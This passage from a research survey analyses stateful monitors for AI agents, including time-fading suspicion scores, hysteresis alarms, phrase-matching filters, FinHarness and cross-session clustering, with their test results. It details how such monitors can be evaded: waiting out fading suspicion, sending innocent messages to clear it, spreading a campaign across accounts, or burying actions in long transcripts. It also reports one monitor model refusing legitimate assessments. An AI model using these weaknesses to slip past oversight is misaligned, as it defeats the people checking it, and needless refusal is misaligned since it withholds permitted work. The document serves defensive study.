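The simple monitor behaved like HEART. It gave a constant alarm in all 20 runs at an interval of zero and never reached the threshold at intervals of 60 seconds or more. But these settings guaranteed the silence at 60 seconds, because no series of errors can reach the 0.7 threshold once the interval exceeds about 52 seconds. If each error added 0.20 instead of 0.15, the score could reach 0.83 at 60 seconds and trigger the alarm. The experiment is good evidence that the interval matters, but the interval at which the monitor's behavior changes depends on the designer's settings.

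Modgil offers a rule for estimating that position. HEART's frustration stays at the threshold if the average evidence per action, r, makes up for what fades between actions:

r ≥ (1 − 2^(−Δ/150)) × (0.7 − 0.1)

If an action adds 0.03 on average, the two sides are equal at an interval of about 11 seconds. For the 20 runs, the rule predicted that the alarm would stop being constant at intervals of 5.6 to 13.4 seconds. The change came between 1 and 30 seconds in every run, but the rule predicted the correct part of that range in only 8, because errors come in bursts, which an average doesn't capture.

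### How fast coding agents work

Modgil ran a small agent loop on five debugging tasks to find out which intervals occur in practice. GPT-5.4-mini made one tool call at a time, and the software logged when each result came back. The 65 intervals had a median of 1.53 seconds. Nine in ten were at most 2.33 seconds, and the longest was 15.87 seconds, during a slow test suite.

At that pace the alarm is almost constant, and an occasional slow step does not turn it off. Without new evidence, frustration takes 88 seconds to fall from its maximum to below 0.7. When Modgil replayed the 20 recordings with the measured intervals in their real order, the score crossed the threshold once and stayed above it in 19 of them.

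The first version of the paper concluded that real coding agents work at constant-alarm speed. The corrected version limits this conclusion to the loop Modgil measured, which used a small, fast model on small programs. It also reports that a production agent with stronger models worked more slowly in a companion study, and that its shorter sessions ended before the score reached its ceiling. The corrections quote Modgil's survey, *SoK: Clocks, Counts, and Evidence Floors in Stateful Runtime Monitoring of AI Agents*, which the paper lists as forthcoming.

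Records of everyday use also point to a slower pace. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) covers about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. The median output lengths and speeds imply about 5 seconds of model time per step for Claude and 6 for Codex. Tools add to that time, and *AgentCgroup* (2026) reports less than 0.5 seconds for reading or editing a file, 4 to 6 seconds for a shell command and about 18 seconds for work handed to a second agent.

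A typical step therefore probably takes between 5 and 12 seconds, the range where Modgil's monitor is most sensitive to the interval. The median number of alarms fell from 16 to 4 as the interval rose from 5 to 15 seconds. A change of model or a slower test suite could move the same monitor from one kind of failure to the other, even if the agent works just as well.

Pauses are even longer when the agent is waiting for a person. Zhu and colleagues found that developers often took so long to read, think and type that the model provider had already discarded its temporary copy of the conversation. Suppose an agent is stuck, its modeled frustration is at the maximum, and the developer replies after five minutes. Two half-lives have passed, so frustration has dropped to about 0.33 and the alarm is off, even though the agent has done nothing in the meantime and the bug is still there.

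### Counting actions instead of seconds

One remedy is to let the score fade with each action. If the simple monitor kept 90% of its score from one action to the next, its verdict would not depend on how fast the agent worked. A 150-second half-life gives the same fading when actions are 23 seconds apart. An error would still add 0.15, and the score would average about 0.7 when 47% of actions were errors. Modgil did not test this version, but some guards for agents already use scores that fade per action.

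The monitor in *FinHarness*, by Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), protects AI agents that handle financial transactions. After each message from the user, its suspicion score becomes the larger of the new message's score and 70% of the old score. A score of 0.30 from a weak sign falls to 0.21 after one innocent message, too low for a warning. Three signs switch off the fading for the rest of the session: a reference to something never mentioned before, a pretended test mode, and an approval code that does not exist. Jia and colleagues did this so that an attacker cannot wait for the suspicion to pass, but a mistaken match with one of these signs also lasts for the rest of the session.

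This suspicion fades with each user message, so it does not fade at all during the many actions an agent may take in response to one message. A separate sum of the risk scores of the last five tool calls triggers a review by a stronger model, acting as judge, when it exceeds 1.0. Five calls that score 0.22 each would trigger the review, though none is alarming alone.

Counting also lets a hostile user clear suspicion by sending innocent messages instead of waiting. In *FinHarness*, wording typical of an attack scores 0.85, and four innocent messages, which could take less than a minute, bring that below the warning level. If the half-life were measured in seconds, extra messages would not help, but the user could come back later.

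*DreamGuard* (2026) describes another guard whose memory fades with each step, but this one keeps a moving average instead of a sum. At each step, the new average is β times the old average plus (1 − β) times the new risk score. The average can never exceed the highest score it has included, so a long series of weak signs does not push it to the ceiling. A second average, over a short recent window, keeps brief rises in risk visible.

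Modgil counts moving averages with half-lives in seconds among the monitors at risk, but they could fail in the opposite way. Modgil's sum gives a constant alarm for an agent that acts every 1.5 seconds, while a moving average could be slow to react to it. Suppose the average has a half-life of 150 seconds and gives each new action more weight after a longer gap. If every action fails, an agent that acts every 60 seconds would bring the average from 0 to 0.7 in five actions. The agent that acts every 1.5 seconds would need about 174 actions, or more than four minutes.

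### A CUSUM that ignores the clock

Modgil also ran the error records through a CUSUM, the running sum used earlier for fading sonar targets. It adds 1 for an error, subtracts an allowance of 0.10 at every action and raises an alarm when the sum reaches 1. Because the rule doesn't depend on time, it raised alarms at the same actions at all nine intervals.

It still gave 26 alarms. Modgil does not state whether that is the total for the 20 runs or a typical number for one run, but the arithmetic suggests one run. Each error adds a net 0.9 to the sum and each clean action subtracts 0.1, so two errors with up to eight clean actions between them set off the alarm. If nothing resets the sum, it tends to keep growing in any run where more than a tenth of the actions are errors, as in nearly all of these runs. The runs averaged 36 actions, so 26 alarms would mean the alarm was on for nearly three-quarters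 of an average run.

The CUSUM thus removed the dependence on speed but still alarmed constantly, because an allowance of 0.10 is too low for debugging, where errors are routine. If healthy agents met errors on 20% of their actions and stuck agents on 60%, an allowance of 0.40 would make the sum tend to fall for healthy agents and rise for stuck ones. A designer needs records of both kinds of agent to choose the allowance.

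### Alarms on a level and alarms on a crossing

Modgil's preferred fix keeps the fading score and changes only the rule for sounding the alarm. A level alarm sounds at every action where the score is at or above 0.7. A crossing alarm sounds once, when the score rises through 0.7, and cannot sound again until the score has dropped below 0.5. The gap between these two thresholds is called hysteresis, and the racing-car tracker described earlier uses it to confirm and keep tracks.

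In one live run of 32 actions, the crossing alarm sounded once, as frustration rose from 0.60 to 0.75. The level alarm was on for 25 of the 32 actions. In the replays, the crossing alarm never sounded more than three times in a run at any interval.

At intervals of up to one second, the crossing alarm sounded exactly once in each of the 20 runs. That is far easier for a person to live with than a constant alarm, but not every alarm was correct, since the agent went on to fix the bug in at least one run. The crossing alarm also does not fix the silence at long intervals. At 150 seconds or more it never sounded, because the score it relies on never reached 0.7.

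A crossing alarm can also miss a second problem. Without new evidence, the frustration score takes about 175 seconds to fall from its maximum to below 0.5. At 1.53 seconds per action, that is 115 uneventful actions, about twice the length of the longest recorded run. If the agent recovered from its first difficulty and then got into a worse one, the score would still be above 0.5, so the monitor would not raise a second alarm. Stale suspicion would then cause a missed alarm instead of a false one.

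Other monitors use hysteresis to decide when an alarm ends. In the *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026), an agent's status changes from "Safe" to "Watch" when its score falls to 85 and returns to "Safe" only at 88. A score that wavers between 84 and 86 causes one change of status instead of many. This monitor normally calculates its score every 60 seconds, however fast the agent acts.

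*OperAItor* (2026), a test bed in which language-model agents run a simulated chemical plant, handles alarms similarly. An alarm for a high reading starts when the reading reaches a limit L and ends only when it drops below L − h, where h is a margin. The operator can acknowledge an alarm, which records that someone has seen it but does not end it. An agent monitor could likewise notify a person once, when the score crosses the limit, and keep displaying the problem for as long as the score stays high.

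Hysteresis does not prevent repeated alerts if the score swings widely enough to cross both thresholds. The business software monitor described in *REGAL* (2026) adds a cooldown, a set period during which it limits repeated alerts about the same measurement at the same severity.

### The right moment to step in

Fewer alarms help only if the remaining ones come when an interruption would be useful. Modgil could compare alarms with human judgment on only one run. Three people read its 56 actions and marked where someone should have stepped in. They marked 8, 6 and 15 actions, but all three never marked the same one. Their agreement was barely above chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.047 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). One of them had first marked 53 actions and had to start again with clearer instructions.

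GPT-5.4-mini never called for an interruption. GPT-5.4, given the whole run so far, called for a "reflect" interruption at 32% of actions, but few of these calls matched the main annotator's marks.

In the later study, Modgil tried four triggers that respond to changes in the score, including the crossing alarm. Together they raised nine alarms on this run. Two fell on actions that at least two people had marked, but both came from a trigger that goes off when frustration has stopped changing. That trigger goes off so often when the score is stuck at its maximum that Modgil did not count the matches as a success.

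Modgil concludes that people do not agree well enough on the right moment to interrupt for any detector to learn it. One run with three annotators is weak evidence for such a general claim. The agent also solved this task without help, so perhaps nobody needed to interrupt it. Researchers could avoid the problem of agreement by interrupting some runs when the alarm sounds, leaving others alone, and comparing how many succeed. Ettifouri and colleagues evaluated their controller for mathematical reasoning in much the same way.

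### When the clock is the right measure

Seconds are a better unit than actions for fading a monitor's memory when a belief can become false while the agent does nothing. Suppose an agent keeps failing because a test server is down. While the agent waits, an engineer may repair the server, so the monitor's suspicion that the agent is stuck becomes less reliable with every minute. If the agent is failing because it has misunderstood the bug, waiting doesn't make that suspicion less reliable.

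Permissions are a clear case where a monitor's memory should fade by the clock. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) includes a rule under which an acceptable action becomes a violation once the person's consent is 48 hours old, even if the agent has done nothing in between. A monitor that only counts actions could not apply this rule. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026), which sets its limits in observations, notes that measuring freshness in physical time would require timestamps.

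*ChronoState* (2026), a study of how language models can account for elapsed time, mentions agents that rely on old context or repeat tool calls needlessly because they ignore the time between turns. It says that sensing systems face the same failures, since they need a trusted measure of elapsed time to tell whether a track is current.

Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, measured how quickly an approval can go out of date. In the systems they study, a language model checks each proposed action before a controller carries it out, and the system keeps changing during the check. If the check takes two seconds and the system updates every quarter of a second, the approval is eight steps old when the controller acts. In five simulators, between 3.4% and 24.7% of approvals that were correct when checked were wrong eight steps later.

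Age alone was a poor guide to which approvals had expired. In two simulators, nearly half of all verdicts, approvals and refusals together, had changed after one step, and the share hardly grew after that. In another, it rose from 16.5% after one step to 32.7% after eight. Shraga and colleagues therefore give each approval its own lifetime:

lifetime in steps = distance from the limit / recent change per step

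Suppose a network may lose at most 10% of its data packets. It currently loses 6%, and the loss rate has recently changed by one percentage point per step, so an approval lasts four steps. If the action would come eight steps after the check, the system uses a safe alternative instead. If the loss rate had changed by only 0.4 points per step, the approval would last ten steps and the action could go ahead.

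With this rule, the share of approvals that expired before use fell to between 0% and 1.8%. In the simulated network, the share fell from 24% to zero with no loss of performance. A fixed maximum age for every approval made performance clearly worse there, with an average reward of −1,200 instead of −960.

These tests used approvals from a program that always applied the stated limit correctly, so they do not show how well the rule would handle a language model's mistakes. The rule can also fail when a calm system changes suddenly, because it assumes the near future will resemble the last few steps. But it estimates the rate of change from the system itself, while HEART's 150-second half-life came from assumptions about people and stayed the same at every speed.

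## Suspicion carried through one long session

A score that fades with time or with each action eventually loses old evidence. Some designers avoid this by keeping everything until the session ends. Their monitor may carry a number forward, such as the highest score so far, or have a language model reread the whole transcript before each verdict. Both methods retain the evidence but can give it the wrong weight.

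### Why an average cannot build up

*Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) describes a score for a filter that sits between an application and a language model and checks every request. The filter has less than a millisecond, which is too short to call another model, so it searches each of the user's messages for phrases typical of attacks, such as a claim that an administrator has already given permission, and scores the message between 0 and 1. It then combines the message scores into one score for the conversation and blocks the request if that score reaches 0.7.

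An obvious way to combine them is a weighted average in which later messages count for more. But no weighted average can exceed the highest score in it. If m is the highest of the scores s₁ to sₙ and every weight w is positive, then

Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ ≤ Σ wᵢm / Σ wᵢ = m

If every message scores 0.5, the average stays at 0.5 however many messages there are, so the conversation never reaches 0.7. Corll tried the average on nine handwritten attacks. Five scored between 0.3 and 0.5, although every user message in them contained a suspicious phrase.

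Corll also writes, mistakenly, that a conversation full of such messages gets the same average as one with a single suspicious message among clean ones. Clean messages pull the average down. With Corll's weights, one 0.5 at the end of a four-message conversation gives an average of 0.17. The average therefore reflects the share of messages that are suspicious but not their number. A designer could make use of the share by lowering the threshold.

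### Peak plus accumulation

Corll's alternative starts from the highest message score and adds to it:

score = peak + 0.45 × (share of messages that match) + 0.15 × (kinds of match − 1) + bonuses

The filter caps the result at 1. It adds 0.2 if the message scores have risen steadily over at least the last three messages, and 0.7 if the user keeps sending nearly the same message. The table compares the formula with the weighted average on three of Corll's examples.

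| Scores of four messages | Kinds of match | Weighted average | Peak plus accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0.3 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| 0, 0.3, 0, 0.5 | 2 | 0.23 | 0.875: block |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.95: block |

Despite its name, the formula accumulates less than a CUSUM does. Its second term is the share of messages that match, so two matches out of two and twenty out of twenty both score 0.95. A running sum of evidence would be much higher after twenty matches than after two. The formula crosses the threshold because it adds this share to the peak.

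Corll tested the filter on 10,654 conversations, of which 588 were attacks. It caught 534 of the attacks, a recall of 90.8%, and wrongly flagged 121 of the 10,066 harmless conversations, a false-positive rate of 1.20%.

The recall is hard to interpret because nearly all the attacks were artificial. Corll took sentences from a public collection of hostile prompts, sorted them into the categories the filter looks for, and assembled them into conversations. The test therefore mainly shows how the formula combines matches once the filter has found them. The filter caught nothing in two other collections, whose attacks use ordinary language without telltale phrases. Corll left both collections out of the results because phrase matching cannot detect such attacks.

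The result also depends on one setting, the factor of 0.45. When Corll raised it from a lower value, recall jumped from 77.4% at 0.375 to 89.8% at 0.400, while false positives barely changed. Several kinds of match have a score of 0.3, and a conversation in which every message matches one of them reaches exactly 0.7 when the factor is 0.4. Corll writes that this tuning used separate data from the final test, but the chart of the tuning results shows the same numbers of attacks and harmless conversations as the final test, so the two datasets may have overlapped.

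### How many alarms would be correct

In Corll's test, 81.5% of the alarms were correct. That figure depends on how common attacks are. They made up 5.5% of the test conversations and are probably much rarer on most services.

Suppose 1,000 out of a million conversations are attacks. The filter catches 908 of them, but it also flags 1.20% of the other 999,000, which is about 12,000 false alarms. Only 7% of the roughly 12,900 alarms are then correct. If one conversation in 10,000 is an attack, fewer than 1% of the alarms are correct.

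If one in 1,000 were an attack, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%, a thirteenth of its present level, for half the alarms to be correct. Better phrase lists might achieve part of that reduction. Corll found that the false alarms came from role-play, creative writing and discussions of what AI can do, where people innocently use the phrases the filter looks for.

Whether 7% is acceptable depends on what the alarm triggers. Blocking users on an alarm would be a poor choice, because 13 innocent people would lose a request for every attacker stopped. The alarm is useful for triggering a slower, more careful check, because it raises the probability of an attack from 0.1% to 7% and the check would have to examine only 1.3% of conversations.

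### What clears a peak

Harmless messages reduce the share of messages that match, but nothing a user writes later can lower the peak score, which stays in the formula until the conversation ends.

Suppose a user's first message asks the model to play a character in a story and scores 0.5. The next ten messages are clean. In the twelfth, the user mentions that a manager has authorized a purchase, which scores 0.3. The conversation now scores 0.5 + 0.45 × 2/12 + 0.15 ≈ 0.73, and the filter blocks the request. The user meant no harm by either message, and the filter would have allowed the twelfth without the earlier role-play. This stale suspicion lasts until the user starts a new conversation.

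Peaks are most likely to cause false alarms early on, when there are few clean messages to offset them. The filter starts scoring at the second user message. If one of the two messages scores 0.5, the conversation scores 0.725 and the filter blocks it. By the third message, the same match would give only 0.65. Corll's real harmless conversations all had at least three user messages. If the test scored each conversation only once, at full length, the filter could raise more false alarms in live use than it did in the test, because in live use it scores the conversation again at every request.

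*Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) instead ends the conversation at the first alarm, so there is no suspicion to clear afterwards. To set the alarm threshold, the paper runs the monitor on recorded attacks and picks the most lenient threshold that stops enough of them in time, meaning before the user sees an unsafe answer. With 60 recorded attacks and a target of 90%, the monitor has to stop 55. This guarantees that a new attack has at least a 90% chance of being stopped in time, provided it comes from the same mix of attacks as the recorded ones.

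A monitor that ended every conversation immediately would satisfy the guarantee, so the guarantee does not protect innocent users. The guarantee also weakens when attackers change their methods. In tests with kinds of attack that were missing from the recorded set, the monitor still reached its target in most cases, but not all.

### Different evidence, different memory

A designer can use different rules for different kinds of evidence. Jia and colleagues' *FinHarness*, the guard for financial agents described earlier, lets most suspicion fade with each new message but keeps it for the whole session after a sign of what they call structural drift, such as an approval code that does not exist.

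Under this rule, whether suspicion fades depends on the kind of evidence, not its strength. Pressure or urgent wording scores 0.85 and fades, while a false approval code scores only 0.70 and stays. The difference makes sense because a customer who was in a hurry may calm down, so a series of ordinary messages is some evidence that the urgency meant nothing, but later messages can't make a false approval code genuine.

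A permanent suspicion does less harm in *FinHarness* than in Corll's filter because it blocks nothing by itself. The guard adds a note listing the signs it found to the agent's instructions, and the agent decides whether to refuse, change its plan or carry on. The suspicion also sets a minimum risk of 0.70 for every later tool call, which is enough to bring in the stronger model by the second call. A customer who writes "as discussed" about a phone call could trigger the suspicion by mistake and would then get closer scrutiny until the session ended, but not an automatic refusal.

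A recheck could settle some of these suspicions, for example by looking for the approval code in the bank's records, but Jia and colleagues do not include such a step.

Mishra and colleagues also give each kind of evidence its own memory. Their monitor compares the current topic with the purpose the user stated at the start, so this signal can fall when the conversation returns to that purpose. To detect whether the model is refusing less often, the monitor uses only about the last six turns. Its record of the sensitive details the model has disclosed never shrinks, because the user still has them.

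For very long sessions, they suggest letting old details fade from that record. This saves memory and bases the score mainly on recent events, but the reason for letting urgent wording fade does not apply to disclosed details, because a detail disclosed 200 turns ago is as useful to the user as one disclosed just now.

### What the tests of *FinHarness* show

Jia and colleagues tested their guard on 107 attacks and 107 legitimate requests from a set of simulated financial tasks. All the systems in the table used the same small model as the agent.

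| System | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with compliance instructions only | 38.3% | 41.1% |
| Small model judges each tool call | 26.2% | 35.5% |
| Stronger model judges each call, sees the last five steps | 17.8% | 36.4% |
| Stronger model judges each call, sees the full history | 20.6% | 36.4% |
| *FinHarness* | 15.0% | 39.3% |
| *FinHarness*, stronger model judges every call | 8.4% | 37.4% |

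*FinHarness* stopped 25 more attacks than the unguarded agent and approved two fewer legitimate requests. (Even without a guard, the agent approved fewer than half of the legitimate requests, so the tasks were difficult for it.) *FinHarness*'s lead over a stronger model that judged every call could be due to chance, but *FinHarness* used that model far less often. When it also used the stronger model for every call, its lead grew to ten attacks, so the scores and notes seem to help the judge.

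None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the memory rules, so a version in which all suspicion faded, or none did, might have performed just as well. The simulated attacks were also fixed in advance, so the tests do not measure how well the guard would work against an attacker who adapted to it.

On a larger set of 856 attacks, *FinHarness* did better than the small judge overall, but it did worse on the 24 that stated the forbidden instruction openly. Six of these succeeded, compared with two for the small judge. In one of the failures, the risk scores added up as intended and brought in the stronger model. It reviewed and approved the next three actions because the request presented them as routine corrections to a record. The guard had kept the evidence and passed it to the judge, which gave more weight to the cover story. Jia and colleagues suggest using a simple rule to reject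 such obvious cases before any model considers them.

### Rereading the transcript

A language model that reads the whole transcript can use details that a score leaves out, and this can work very well in short conversations. Mishra and colleagues compared several monitors on 972 conversations with three user messages each, including 750 attacks written by people. Their small network, which carries a summary of numerical signals from turn to turn, reached an AUROC of 0.919. Qwen3Guard, a language model trained to moderate conversations, read the text and reached 0.997. But Llama Guard 3, another such model, reached only 0.695, so access to the full text was not enough.

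Reading more can even make a monitor worse. In *Conf-Guard*, Zhang and colleagues ran a small version of Llama Guard 3 with and without the earlier part of each conversation, and set its threshold so that it refused 5% of harmless conversations. On one set of attacks, 22.1% succeeded when the model saw only the latest turn and 42.8% when it also saw the history. Adding the history made the results clearly worse in all eight comparisons with AI-written attacks and made little difference in the four with human-written attacks. The table above shows a weaker version of the same pattern, with the judge that saw the full history letting through three more attacks than the judge that saw five steps.

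Long transcripts can also make a monitor suspicious of harmless runs. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) used simulated runs in which an agent reads a woman's emails, works out how much she owes her friends and pays them. Each harmful run had a harmless version that was identical except for the violation, such as paying the wrong person. They lengthened the runs with ordinary searches of emails and files, and asked seven Claude models to rate how suspicious each run was from 1 to 5.

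In transcripts of more than 30,000 tokens, the standard monitors rated the harmless runs higher than the harmful ones. Yang and colleagues measure this with the suspicion gap, the average rating of harmful runs minus that of harmless runs. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap shrank to almost zero in transcripts of more than 50,000 tokens. Lowering the threshold would not help in such cases, because the monitor would then flag harmless runs along with harmful ones.

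Some monitors gave no rating. When the violation involved splitting up a large payment, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to assess any transcript shorter than 40,000 tokens, apparently because it mistook the task for a request to help with money laundering.

### A ledger of facts

Yang and colleagues address this by separating the task of finding the facts from the task of judging them. One model reads the full transcript and writes a ledger, a short list of relevant events in neutral language. A second model receives only the ledger, compares it with the safety rules and gives the rating. If the user has said that the agent may spend money only from the resort budget, the ledger would record that restriction and the budget that each payment came from. The second model can then compare a few lines instead of searching 50,000 tokens.

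With the ledger, Claude Sonnet 4.5's suspicion gap rose above 1.5 for most of the four kinds of violation, even in the longest transcripts. The neutral wording also prevented the refusals. All seven models improved at detecting payments from a forbidden budget, but the weakest, Claude Haiku 3.5, gained little on the harder violations.

The neutral wording sometimes hid the pattern in split payments, because the ledger listed the transfers too blandly for the judge to recognize it. The judge never sees the transcript, so it cannot recover anything the first model leaves out.

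The comparison also favors the ledger for a reason unrelated to length. Yang and colleagues gave the model that compiled the ledger separate instructions for each kind of violation, specifying what sort of fact to look for. The standard monitor had only a general instruction to watch for concerning behavior.

Such a hint can make a large difference by itself. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) asked nine language models to detect when an assistant had answered a customer with someone else's data. In the easiest version, the answer was the wrong type of value, such as a blood group instead of a delivery address, and a 20-line program caught every case. The models averaged only 58.9%, and guessing would give 50%. When Xu told them to check whether the answer was the right type of value, their average rose to 83.8%. Some of the ledger's benefit may come from the hint, so a fairer comparison would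 give a general monitor the same hint.

A method without this advantage also helped. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether monitors could identify which of a coding agent's decisions the user should check. Their software uses fixed rules, not a language model, to group each user request with the agent's actions and replies and to sort these groups by task. Every item keeps its original text and its place in the record, so the monitor judges the evidence itself, not a summary.

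The test used 100 real coding sessions in which the user had later objected to something the agent did, with the objection removed from the record. Three models from 2026 tried to identify the decision the user had objected to and cite the evidence for it. When they read the original record, they cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 66.7% of the shortest third of sessions but only 42.2% of the longest third. Organizing the record first, without adding any evidence, raised the second figure to 53.0%. This closed less than half of the gap, but it shows that the arrangement of the evidence matters.

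A model could find the right evidence and still misunderstand it. With an organized record, one of the eight models that Sun and colleagues tested on these sessions found correct evidence more often (58%, up from 54%), but it described the decisions no more accurately.

Xu points to a related result by Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland (2026), who studied attacks spread over a series of code changes. A monitor that tracked suspicious links between the changes did much better than monitors that simply saw more of the history. Combined with other monitors, it reduced the share of gradual attacks that went undetected from 93% to 47%.

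### When the transcript is very long

Coding agents often produce transcripts of more than 500,000 tokens, ten times the length at which Yang and colleagues' monitors broke down. In *Classifier Context Rot*, Martin and Roger tested newer models on transcripts this long and found a different error. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 missed dangerous actions 2 to 30 times as often in very long transcripts as in short ones, but did not become too suspicious of harmless work.

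Periodic reminders in the transcript, telling the monitor what to look for, partly corrected this. Martin and Roger expect that better training could help further. A designer could also run the monitor at regular intervals during the session, so that it judges each action while the action is still recent.

Even when a monitor rereads the whole transcript, an action can lose influence on the verdict as the text around it grows. Earlier tests seldom used transcripts of more than 100,000 tokens, so they probably overstate monitors' reliability on long sessions. Designers need to measure both missed attacks and false alarms at the transcript lengths expected in use.

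## Misuse spread across sessions and accounts

A monitor that rereads a whole session still starts the next one with no evidence. Someone who wants forbidden help can spread the work over several sessions or accounts so that each conversation looks harmless by itself. To catch this, a monitor has to keep evidence after a session ends and link the pieces that belong together. If it links the wrong pieces, it may count one person's requests as evidence against another.

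### Clustering weak signals

In 2026, researchers built an online monitor that looks for cyberattacks by combining evidence from many users' conversations. They compared it with a standard monitor, which scores one conversation at a time. The new monitor is stateful, meaning that it remembers earlier requests. It handles each request in six steps:

1. A fast scorer estimates how suspicious the request is.
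2. An embedding model turns the text into a vector, a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.
3. The monitor compares this vector with the center of each existing cluster and assigns the request to the closest match.
4. If the request is suspicious enough, the monitor stores it in the cluster with its score and session number.
5. The monitor adds up the highest scores in the cluster.
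6. If the request or the cluster total passes a threshold, a second model reads the most suspicious items together and decides whether to allow the request.

Suppose the stateful monitor adds the five highest scores, whenever they arrived, and the threshold for the total is 2. Five requests from five accounts, each scoring 0.45, total 2.25 and bring in the second model, though none would have done so alone. *FinHarness*, the guard for financial agents, uses a similar sum within one session, but it adds the five most recent scores instead of the highest.

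The design draws on methods for clustering streams of data and also resembles radar tracking. Assigning a request to a cluster is like matching an echo to a tentative track, and the second model's verdict takes the place of the M-of-N rule.

A cluster has no equivalent of a miss, however, so its total does not fall while the stored items remain, even after a quiet week or a series of harmless requests.

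The second model's instructions tell it to give more weight to evidence from several sessions than to repetition within one. Some of the sonar rules described earlier similarly require hits from different sensors. The instructions also tell the model not to refuse a request just because it mentions vulnerabilities or security competitions, and warn that the policy may block legitimate defensive work.

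### Results on simulated traffic

The developers mixed attack campaigns, each consisting of many conversations, with 10 or 100 times as many harmless conversations.

| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
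| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |

With 100 times as much harmless traffic, the stateful monitor caught almost 11 percentage points more campaigns than the standard monitor at the same false-positive rate. To catch 85% of campaigns, it flagged fewer than half as many harmless conversations.

The developers report that the stateful monitor's advantage over the standard one narrows as harmless traffic grows. At the lower traffic level, with a false-positive rate of 2.72%, the stateful monitor would miss about 16% of campaigns and the standard one 25%, a reduction of more than a third. At the higher level, the stateful monitor missed 34% and the standard one 45%, a reduction of about a quarter. The gap in percentage points doesn't show this narrowing, because it is about 9 points at the lower level and 11 at the higher. The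 comparisons at the two levels use different false-positive rates, so they are only a rough guide.

Part of the decline may come from harmless requests crowding out the attack. Suppose an attack leaves five requests in a cluster, each scoring 0.45, and 2% of the harmless requests there score higher. One harmless request outranks the attack if the cluster contains 50 of them, but ten do if it contains 500. If a second model is given only the top ten items, none of the attack's requests then reach it.

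The number of false alarms grows too. At the higher traffic level, there are 10,000 harmless conversations and 100 attack conversations, and the monitor flags 147 of the harmless ones. A public service probably has far more than 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one.

Detection also came earlier. The 99th-percentile detection time was 25.4 harmful steps at the setting that caught 85.0% of campaigns, compared with 37.2 for the standard monitor at a setting that caught 68.3%. That is about a third fewer steps, but some of the reduction may come from a more lenient threshold, since the settings differ. The slowest detections still came after about 25 harmful steps, so the monitor did more to limit campaigns than to prevent them.

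The added delay was negligible for about 99% of traffic, because most requests need only scoring and cluster assignment. The second model slows down the rest. The computation needed to assign a request and the memory required both grow in proportion to the number of clusters.

### When ambiguous items stay too long

Six testers then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor, with full access to its scores and clusters. They produced more than 100,000 attacks from 1,159 user accounts and found two weaknesses in the memory.

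One problem was that the monitor could split evidence from a single campaign between neighboring clusters, which delayed the review. A radar tracker has the same problem when it splits the echoes from one aircraft between two tracks, so neither has enough hits to be confirmed. The developers changed the monitor to assign each request to a group of related clusters.

The other weakness was that ambiguous items stayed in the clusters too long and caused many false positives. In the example above, five ambiguous requests from five unrelated users, made over three months, would keep the total above 2. Every later request assigned to that cluster, however harmless, would then go to the second model, which would read it alongside the same five old items. Suspicion within one conversation ends when the conversation does, but suspicion in a shared cluster has no natural end and may affect people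 who had nothing to do with the original requests.

To fix this, the developers made the monitor remove duplicates, so ten copies of one request count once. The monitor also ranks the remaining items by how suspicious they are and passes only the top ones to the second model. An ambiguous item therefore drops out of the review once enough more suspicious items arrive.

Neither change uses an item's age. A request from three months ago that scored 0.6 still ranks above one from this morning that scored 0.5. If no higher-scoring items arrive in a cluster, the old ambiguous ones stay at the top. The changes limit how much weak evidence reaches the second model, but they don't remove it as it ages.

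The monitor could rank items by a score that fades with time. With a half-life of 30 days, the old request's 0.6 would shrink to 0.075 after three months and no longer matter. But if an attacker sent one request a month, each scoring 0.45, the total would be only 0.87 after five requests, compared with 2.25 without fading. The designer has to decide how slow a campaign the monitor should still catch.

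Limiting the memory by rank has some independent support. In *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, Azarafrooz (2026) gave one model three kinds of access to the same simulated traffic: each session separately, the complete log, or a list of the 50 messages ranked most significant. Of the 14 harmless scenarios designed to look suspicious, the model wrongly flagged nine when reading sessions separately, seven with the complete log and three with the ranked list.

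The ranked list also did best on the harder version of the attacks, catching 19 of 26, compared with 13 for the complete log and 14 for separate sessions. The longest log took up less than 15% of the model's context window, so all the evidence fit, but the model often failed to pick it out from the harmless messages. With so few scenarios, Azarafrooz treats the results as directional only. Whenever a new message changes the order of the ranked list, the model has to reprocess much of what it had already read.

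In the testers' attacks, the stateful monitor's memory was most useful across sessions, where the monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up. Within one conversation, the flagging rate rose over the first few thousand tokens and then leveled off. The monitor even helped against ordinary jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its rules, because people reuse variants of the same request under different accounts.

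### An inventory of capabilities

Isak and Dressman (2026) argue in *Magnet* that a monitor shouldn't carry forward a suspicion score. A user can reword a request to make it look innocent, and a filter that keeps only the most suspicious messages may discard one that becomes important later. Their detector, also called Magnet, instead records what the user has obtained.

Experts first divide each kind of attack into the capabilities it requires. Phishing, for instance, might require a form that captures passwords, an email template and hosting instructions. After each session, a language model reads only the assistant's side of the conversation and marks every capability on the list as 1 if the assistant supplied it and 0 if it did not. Magnet combines these marks over all of the user's sessions with a logical OR:

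V = v₁ OR v₂ OR … OR vₙ

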